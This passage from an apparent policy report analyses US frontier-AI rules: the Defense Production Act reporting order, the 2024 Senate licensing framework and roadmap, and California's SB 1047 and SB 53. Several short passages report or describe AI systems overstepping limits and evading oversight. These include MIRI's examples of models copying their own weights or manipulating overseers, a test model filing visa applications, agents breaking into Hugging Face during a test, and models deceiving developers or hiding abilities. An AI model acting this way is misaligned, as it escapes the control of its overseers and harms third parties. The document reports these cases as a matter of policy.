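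The complaint about overuse extends beyond AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have made the Act a general tool of economic intervention by continually widening the meaning of national defence.

Commerce replied first by citing the Act, which lets the president require reports from any person where necessary to administer the law, expressly including information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The bureau already surveyed other industries under the same power. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models would be available to them, how reliable those models were and whether an enemy could sabotage them.

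That is a good argument for asking about planned models, computing clusters and cybersecurity. It is a weaker argument for requesting test results on whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon, which have little to do with what American factories can produce. The bureau answered that the defence industry must prepare for enemies who use such models. By that reasoning, almost any dangerous product could come under the Act, which is what the critics feared.

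A permanent quarterly duty was also harder to describe as an industry study than a single survey. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges do not have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Commerce would have had to persuade a court that its reading was the best one. No court ruled on the question before the order ended. The single survey would probably have survived a lawsuit, because Congress had clearly authorised the government to collect information from industry.

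### Revocation and what remained by late 2026

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it, and to suspend or undo anything that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

The proposed rule had not become final. Public comments had closed on 11 October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in a copy from that November. No final version or formal withdrawal appears to have followed. Commerce had taken more than ten months to move from the order to a proposal, and the delay mattered because a final rule would have outlasted the order, at least for a while. To repeal it, the department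 would normally have had to propose the repeal and take comments. Without a final rule, revoking the order was enough to end the reporting.

None of the federal measures of 2026 restored Biden's reporting scheme. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked companies to let the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary. In October the White House's new AI task force told all AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, calling this a national security obligation. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic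 disclosure*, the task force did not mention any penalty or means of enforcement. Incident reports also arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas under Biden's scheme officials could learn about a model before it existed. No federal rule now gives officials advance knowledge of who is building frontier models. The closest substitute will be New York's registration law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

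The Defense Production Act, which provided the power behind the 2023 order, has outlasted the order. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a House committee had voted 41–0 for a five-year extension. The Act evidently continued in some form, since the administration was preparing to use it in October to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to industrial 3D printing. Newsroom America lists the survey under the same Act. If the survey power remains in force, a president could survey AI developers again without a vote in Congress.

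## The 2024 Senate framework for extreme AI risks and the roadmap that left licensing out

On 16 April 2024, four senators proposed a federal licence for releasing the largest future AI models. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. They sent the proposal to a working group of senators under Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, which was preparing a roadmap for all of the Senate's work on AI. The working group published the roadmap on 15 May, and the section on AI risks does not mention licences.

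### The four risks

Romney's group wanted Congress to guard against AI that helps someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In their letter to Schumer's group, they also listed disinformation, fraud, bias and job losses, but left those to other proposals (Office of Senator Angus King, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024).

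The senators relied on warnings from officials and on early experiments. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had told a Senate committee in September 2023 that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Researchers at RAND and several universities had found that some models could produce material useful for a biological attack. The senators conceded that a determined person, particularly an expert, could already find much of this material online, but argued that the danger would grow once an amateur could get it all from one tool by asking simple questions.

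None of this showed that a model had made a weapon easier to build in practice, which may be why the senators limited their plan to future models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, describes these models as "still yet to be developed".

The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), as it appears in AGORA, would cover models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, the figure in Biden's order, and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. It has no revenue test, and the government would regularly reconsider the compute figure.

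The senators' framework used one threshold for every kind of model, which left a gap in its coverage of biological risks. The protein model ESM3 exceeded the lower biological threshold in Biden's order but would have been a hundred times too small for the framework, even though biological weapons came first on the senators' list of risks.

### Hardware, training and release

The framework has separate rules for computing hardware, training and release. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report large purchases or rentals to an oversight body and verify their customers' identities, especially those of foreign customers. A developer that did not disclose a planned training run could therefore still appear in its cloud provider's report.

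Developers would notify the oversight body when developing a frontier model and before training it, but they would not need permission. They would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent anyone from stealing the model or leaking it early. The oversight body might also require reports on both.

Developers would need a licence only to release a model. The oversight body would evaluate only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. It could not refuse a licence on the grounds that a model was biased or likely to put people out of work.

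The licence would also determine how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model could get a licence for open-source release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. For example, the oversight body could let a company publish the weights of a model with little ability in biology, but allow only laboratories it had checked to use one that could help design a virus. This largely answers the complaint that licensing amounts to a ban on open models.

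The senators were much clearer than Blumenthal and Hawley had been in 2023 about which models would need a licence and when. But they gave no deadline for a decision, no measure of "sufficient" safeguards, no source of funding and no penalty for releasing a model without a licence.

They also left open who would issue the licences, and offered Congress four options:

- A new interagency body could follow the example of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments review foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security.
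- The Commerce Department could do the work through the Bureau of Industry and Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards.
- The Energy Department could use its National Laboratories.
- A new agency could take on risks that do not fit any existing one.

An interagency committee would suit the decision on release, because experts on pathogens, nuclear weapons and hacking already work in different departments. It would be less suited to checking a developer's security month after month, which is closer to what bank examiners do and needs permanent staff. The senators wanted AI scientists and engineers on the staff whichever option Congress chose.

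### The objection about loss of control

The senators invited public comments by 17 May. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans, called the framework an excellent first step but objected that it dealt only with people misusing a model (MIRI, 2024). MIRI argued that a model could also cause a catastrophe through its own behaviour, even when its user was careful and meant well. Its examples included a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own weights to another computer or manipulates the people in charge of it.

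Like Anderljung and colleagues, MIRI worried about what could happen before release, and it wanted regular tests for such behaviour from training onward. It also asked for outside audits, because developers should not be "grading their own homework", and for a compute threshold that the regulator could lower. It estimated that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. If so, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many, and need no licence.

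The objection was a good one, and it looks stronger since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The senators could reply that cyberattacks were already on their list, and their text does not require the attacker to be human. But their letter was about terrorists, hostile states and other "bad actors", and a licence at release would have come too late to prevent an attack that started in testing.

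Measurement was a bigger difficulty. To test for misuse, experts can choose a dangerous task and see whether someone with the model can do it. MIRI pointed out that a test for autonomy has to find everything a model can do, and that nobody had a reliable method for this. A duty to report autonomous behaviour was therefore easier to justify than a refusal based on it.

### The December 2024 bill

On 19 December 2024 Romney's group, now including Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary for Artificial Intelligence Safety. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would help it compete with AI companies for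 engineers. Eight other agencies would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more.

The bill added radiological weapons, such as "dirty bombs" that scatter radioactive material, to the original four risks. A developer would release a model in these steps:

1. The office designs a test of how far a model increases the five risks above a baseline. The baseline is what a person could do without access to any model covered by the bill.

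2. The developer runs the test itself and sends the office the results, with written notice that it wants to release the model.

3. The Under Secretary may open a review, which must end within 90 days of accepting the notice. The office can ask for more material during this time.

4. If the model still poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit its release and must explain why.

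5. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Each has a limit of 90 days.

If an amateur could complete four of the ten steps towards making a toxin with a search engine and a small open model, and seven with the new model, the office would assess the extra three. The baseline excludes only models covered by the bill, so it would rise as smaller models improved, and the test would become easier to pass. The bill also leaves unclear whether the "person" in the baseline is an amateur or a trained chemist, which could decide the result.

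The bill dropped the framework's licence requirement, so a developer could release a model without first getting permission, unless the government objected. The Under Secretary could let a model through without review. An understaffed office would have held up every release under the framework but let most of them through under the bill.

The bill did not expressly require a developer to wait until the 90 days ended. A company could arguably have given notice one day and released its model the next, before any review began. The Commerce Secretary could have closed this gap through regulations on timing, which the bill allowed. Without such regulations, a prohibition might have come after the weights were already on thousands of computers. By contrast, a refusal, a second review and an appeal could together have taken about nine months, a long time in an industry that releases new models every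 few weeks.

Along with the licence, the bill dropped two other parts of the framework. It gave the office no express power to approve a limited release, such as one to vetted customers only, and did not require developers to announce a training run in advance. The office would probably have learned about most large runs anyway, because developers would have had to report on their security and on how they tested models for the five risks during development. The bill kept the rules on hardware, which would have required owners of very large data centres to report the centres' locations, and sellers of advanced chips and cloud services to identify their foreign customers.

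The bill defines a covered model as one "accessible to users in the United States". This would have included foreign models on sale in America, which the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule left out. Read literally, though, the definition excludes models that nobody outside the company can use yet, the kind the office was supposed to review. A court would probably have interpreted it to include them, but a developer's lawyers could have argued for the literal reading.

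The bill did not include MIRI's main request. In MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the bill as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment", but the text does not support the claim about misalignment. The bill barred the office from requiring evaluation of any risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a model's deception of its operators would have been a concern only if it affected one of those five risks. The office also could not lower the compute threshold. The Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, and Congress would have to pass them.

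Under the 2024 bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations carried a fine of up to $1 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill makes $1 million a day the minimum fine, but gives the government no power to refuse a release. The 2024 bill was therefore closer to a licensing system, despite its smaller fines.

The bill authorised $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Unlike the largest banks, developers would not have paid for their own supervision.

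The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight" of frontier AI. The bill had no realistic chance of passing because the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, two weeks after it was introduced. Romney left the Senate the same day. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists the introduction as the only action on the bill, and AGORA classes it as defunct.

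### What the closed forums heard

Schumer had started work on AI long before Romney's group wrote to him. Between September and December 2023, he and Senators Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota), Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Martin Heinrich (D-New Mexico) held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. The public could not attend, so information about the discussions comes from participants, official summaries and written statements.

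Two days after the first forum, Communications Daily (2023) reported that AI licensing was gaining momentum in Congress. Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Elizabeth Warren had already introduced what the publication called the first bill to envision an AI licensing regime.

The guests at the first forum, on 13 September, included Sam Altman, who had asked for licences in May, and the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Union leaders, civil rights campaigners and researchers also attended. According to TIME, everyone agreed when Schumer asked whether some sort of legislation would be needed. Axios (2023) reported that a new agency "came up a lot", and Schumer said afterwards that there was support for one in the room, though he had not backed it himself. Support for an agency did not necessarily mean support for licences, since an agency might only collect reports.

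The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about extreme risks. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists regulatory bodies, risk thresholds and regulatory capture among the topics. Participants recalled that the group quickly dismissed the theory that companies like OpenAI wanted regulation to keep out competitors.

The 17 guests disagreed about how serious the danger was. Schumer asked them all to estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) would lead to disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that a number of them answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer said that Congress must "create and enforce guardrails" to prevent a race to the bottom, but he did not mention licences.

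### The roadmap of May 2024

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024) is 31 pages long and covers subjects from jobs and elections to copyright and war. In the section on AI risks, the four senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". Both measures were voluntary, and the industry would set its own standards.

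In the roadmap, the senators asked Senate committees to consider "a resilient risk regime that focuses on the capabilities of AI systems". Such a regime would cover a model because of what it could do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Experts at the forums had also suggested rules based on compute, parameter count and how people use a system. The senators preferred capabilities but accepted that a "proxy" might be needed where tests could not yet measure them. Training compute is the obvious proxy, so the roadmap did not rule out a threshold like 10^26 operations.

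The roadmap asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". Romney's group had proposed an answer four weeks earlier. The roadmap likewise called for a better definition of AGI and an estimate of its risk before any policy.

One proposal in the national security section was potentially stricter than a licence. The senators asked committees to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons secrets. A company with a licence can sell its model to the public, which classification would prevent.

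The senators were much firmer about money in the roadmap. They wanted federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a target set by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. That is 640 times the $50 million that Romney's bill later authorised for its review office.

| | Framework of April 2024 | Roadmap of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
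| Subject | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks | Almost all of AI policy |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or intended for a sensitive field | No definition, but a preference for rules based on capabilities |
| Hardware | Sellers and cloud companies report large deals and vet customers | Committees study new export-control powers and security features on chips |
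| Before training | Notice to the oversight body | No notice |
| Before release | Evaluation and a licence | Committees decide when an evaluation should be compulsory |
| Open models | Permitted if low-risk | Committees study the options |
| Oversight body | Four options | No new regulator |
| Money | No figure | At least $32 billion a year for non-defence innovation |

Romney's group had settled on a licence but not on who would issue it, while Schumer's group left open whether anyone should have to test a model. This is partly because the roadmap covered all of AI policy and could not go into detail on everything. But it mentioned using AI to manage space debris, so it could also have included a line asking a committee to consider licences. The roadmap came out two days before the deadline for comments on Romney's framework, too early to draw on most of the replies.

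### Why licensing dropped out

The best-supported explanation for the omission is lack of agreement. The working group wrote that the roadmap identified "areas of consensus", so one member's objection could easily have kept an idea out. Young was probably sceptical. Akin's *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023) reports that in August 2023, before the first forum, he said that he did not expect sweeping AI legislation and that many existing laws merely needed to be applied. By Russell's account, the guests at the eighth forum could not agree that there was an extreme risk to guard against.

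There is some evidence against this. Young said in November that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government but had found no very significant disputes. But people can agree that AI needs some law and still disagree about licences. Party alone would not explain such a disagreement, since two of the four senators who proposed the licence were Republicans.

The working group's deference to committees explains why the roadmap contained no finished bill, but not why it was silent on licensing. After the last forum, Rounds said that it was time for the committees to step in. In May, Schumer said that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). But the working group was still willing to tell committees what it supported. It endorsed several bills by name, including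 one to give researchers access to computing power.

Industry pressure is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Technology companies had excellent access to the forums. At the ninth, on national security, Miller counted two civil society groups and one union among 21 guests. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, attended the first and last forums and had chaired the commission that produced the $32 billion target. The industry could have influenced the spending plans through these connections.

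There is no public record of companies asking the working group to drop licensing, and Altman had publicly supported it. Many start-ups and investors opposed licensing, and their pressure may well have influenced the group, but nobody has documented this.

The senators were concerned about competition with China. Schumer referred to China or its government eight times in about 450 words when he opened the ninth forum, and the roadmap warns of a race with the Chinese Communist Party. This concern helps explain the roadmap's emphasis on research funding, but it doesn't explain well why the roadmap left out licences, because Romney's group was just as worried about foreign rivals. The group insisted in its letter that American companies must keep their advantage, and it put "American Dominance" in the title of a bill to let the government block a release.

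The approaching election was probably another reason the roadmap left licensing out. The Washington Times (2024) described the outlook for a comprehensive AI law as grim, with less than six months until the election. A licensing system needs a long statute and probably a new office, so it was natural to leave it for later.

### Critics and defenders

Most civil society groups were disappointed, and some were furious. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, a research institute critical of large technology companies, called the forums "a stalling tactic" in Miller and Hendrix (2024), *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. They wanted the government to require companies to show their products were safe before release, a requirement close to a licence. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the senators had produced a plan for developing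 AI but no meaningful plan for regulating it.

Many other critics had different complaints. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on an AI Bill of Rights in the Biden White House, thought the closed process had stripped out public benefit, corporate accountability and fundamental rights. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the roadmap gave little attention to discrimination in housing and hiring, and Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" only three times in the report. Romney's framework would not have satisfied these critics either, because its licence covered only the four extreme risks. Those who wanted strict rules for frontier models were asking for a different law from those who wanted protection from everyday AI, which made it easier for the Senate not to pass either one.

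IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the roadmap and said the company would help put it into practice. *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the fact that the roadmap largely avoided a new AI regulator and compulsory licences or audits.

Schumer's defence was that innovation was his "North Star" but needed guardrails, because damage to security or civil rights would limit what AI could achieve. He argued that separate bills could move as soon as they were ready, without waiting for agreement on the rest. That was a sensible strategy for a divided Senate. In an early test, the Senate Rules Committee took up three bills on AI in elections the day the roadmap came out. Schumer had named Amy Klobuchar's work on the subject as almost ready, but none of the three bills became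 law.

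## California: from SB 1047 to the large frontier developer tier of SB 53

In August 2024, three months after the US Senate published its roadmap, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take care to prevent a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much less demanding bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 created the category of "large frontier developer", and New York now has its own version of that category.

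### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models based on the amount and cost of the computing used to train them, regardless of the developer's size. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

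As computing got cheaper, the cost test would have let developers use more of it before the bill applied. On the European Commission's figures, H100 chips running at half their peak speed take about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that training run would cost $112 million, and the bill would apply. At $1, it would cost $56 million, and a developer could use almost 1.8 × 10^26 operations before reaching the $100 million floor. A state agency could have changed the compute figures from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost floor, apart from yearly inflation adjustments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited this floor when it told lawmakers that the bill's requirements were "not onerous".

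Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to protect a model against sophisticated hackers, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, all before training began. The protocol had to set out how the company would test for "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a poorly supervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the state Attorney General the full version on request.

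Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for much beyond training and evaluation. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill has no such limit on internal use.

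No official had to approve a release. The developer judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the Attorney General could dispute that judgement in court and ask for an injunction. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat.

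SB 1047 also required a yearly outside audit from 2026, a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident. The bill required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work.

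The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety and one member each from the AI industry and the open-source community. None could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board would have approved the state's rules on thresholds and audits and its guidance on preventing harm, but it would not have examined companies itself. An earlier draft would have created a body closer to a supervisor. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would have reviewed developers' annual certification reports and advised the Attorney General on possible violations.

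### The veto

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. In his veto message he wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

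The protein model ESM3 is a real example of the gap Newsom described. It would have fallen below the bill's threshold, as it would under the Romney group's framework. But that is a reason to add small, dangerous models to the bill. Adding them would have put duties on many more developers, and Newsom was also worried about curtailing innovation.

His complaint about settings makes sense for a program that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it, but less sense for the theft of a model's weights or an escape from a test, which can happen before the model has any customers. Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that the only alternative to rules on development was to restrict what people do with dangerous systems, and that nobody could enforce such restrictions.

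Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Newsom did not discuss these opponents in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. The law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a test of company size, so he probably objected more to the burden of SB 1047's duties than to its way of choosing models.

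### The working group report

In September 2024 Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to recommend a better approach. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish how they manage risks and outsiders check what they publish.

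The group warned against leaving risk information with the companies, citing the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. It wanted protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for independent researchers who test models. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could report them voluntarily.

Bommasani and colleagues considered independent evaluation essential, because a developer can disclose only what it has found out. Outsiders are more numerous and more varied than any company's own testers, and have no commercial stake in the result. People who commented on the March draft pointed out that the field was immature, with no agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models.

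The group agreed with Heim and Koessler that a training compute threshold works best as a first filter that is easy to apply. It advised against general tests of company size, since a small firm can build a powerful model, as China's DeepSeek had, and a large firm from another industry might only be trying AI out. It also wanted the state to be able to replace the measure, as well as adjust the threshold, if the measure stopped working.

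### How SB 53 changed in the legislature

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The Attorney General was to update that definition by regulation from 2027, but could not extend it to poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained these provisions, and the amendments Wiener had agreed to make, in an analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

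Most of the July amendments strengthened the bill. They lowered the cutoff for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. A developer would have to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. From 2030, an independent auditor would check every year whether the developer was following its safety protocol. The 2030 start date gave the auditing industry about four years to grow. The main concession was an exemption for developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less, a figure that Anthropic had used in a proposal that month.

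Amendments dated 5 September reversed much of this in response to the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed them before a hearing on 11 September. The amendments removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also took away the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, and required the Department of Technology to advise the legislature on it every year. The Attorney General could have changed the definition alone, but the legislature would have to pass a new law, which the governor could veto.

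| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Who can change the test | A state agency, with the board's approval (compute figures only) | The Attorney General | The legislature |
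| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ban on release | If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

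The amendments that raised the revenue test to $500 million also created a tier with lighter duties for developers below it. A developer with $300 million in revenue escaped most of the duties it would have had in July, but one with $50 million, which had been exempt in July, gained a few.

The September amendments also narrowed the definition of a "critical safety incident". The July text required a developer to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the final text requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would probably have no duty to tell the state. This may be the worst loss in the September amendments, since early reports are meant to let officials act before anyone is hurt.

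Two other changes made it harder for outsiders to learn about problems. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, but the act has them send confidential summaries to the state instead. Whistleblower protection for contractors was also removed, so the act does not protect an outside tester who reports an alarming finding.

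Despite these concessions, the main business groups still opposed the bill unless lawmakers changed it further. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also quoted the working group's advice against tests based on company size. Anthropic supported the bill, which it preferred to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, but approved the final one 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

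### What the enacted law asks for

In GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Without the affiliate rule, a big company could avoid the large tier by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

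The count of computing used includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run, which the Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule left unclear. A start-up that modifies someone else's very large model is probably not a frontier developer, since it has not used that much computing itself. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would cover such a start-up.

Every frontier developer must:

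- publish a short transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company;
- report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them, and tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
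- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models;
- let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers and violations to the authorities without retaliation.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
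- add to each transparency report a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
- give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on what it is doing about them.

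The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the danger thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could adopt a high danger threshold and weak safeguards and still comply if it described both accurately.

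The law's force comes from the duty to follow the framework. A developer that ignores its published safety policy can now be fined, whereas before SB 53 it risked little more than embarrassment. But the duty also encourages developers to write vaguely, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider" outside testing than a promise to allow two months of it.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under 20 minutes, so the deterrent depends on publicity and on how many violations a court counts. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that never published a transparency report would break the law but face no fine under that clause.

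SB 53 uses a size threshold to select companies, as banking law does, but mainly requires them to disclose information. Developers do not need permission to train or release a model, and they pay no fee towards oversight. The act creates no supervisor. The Office of Emergency Services receives documents and reviews incident reports, but the act does not let it inspect a company, order a test or delay a release.

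### The first year in force

The act took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers already had documents of the kind it requires. Anthropic told lawmakers in its letter of support that it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it evaluates and reduces risks, and a system card on each model's abilities and limits. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. The act lets developers use a system card as the transparency report, so they could largely keep their existing practices.

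The first prominent accusation came in February. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, believed OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

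OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune, the company admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods on its own.

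The dispute exposes a weakness in the law, because OpenAI wrote the rule unclearly and then explained what it meant when releasing the model in question. A court might accept that explanation, or treat it as a change to the framework that needed its own justification. Only the Attorney General can bring the question to court, and a watchdog's complaint does not oblige him to do so. Still, disclosure worked as intended, since the Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because the framework and the safety report were public.

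In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which tested the narrowed definition of an incident. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. There were no known injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered a loss of control that damaged property. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own initiative if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

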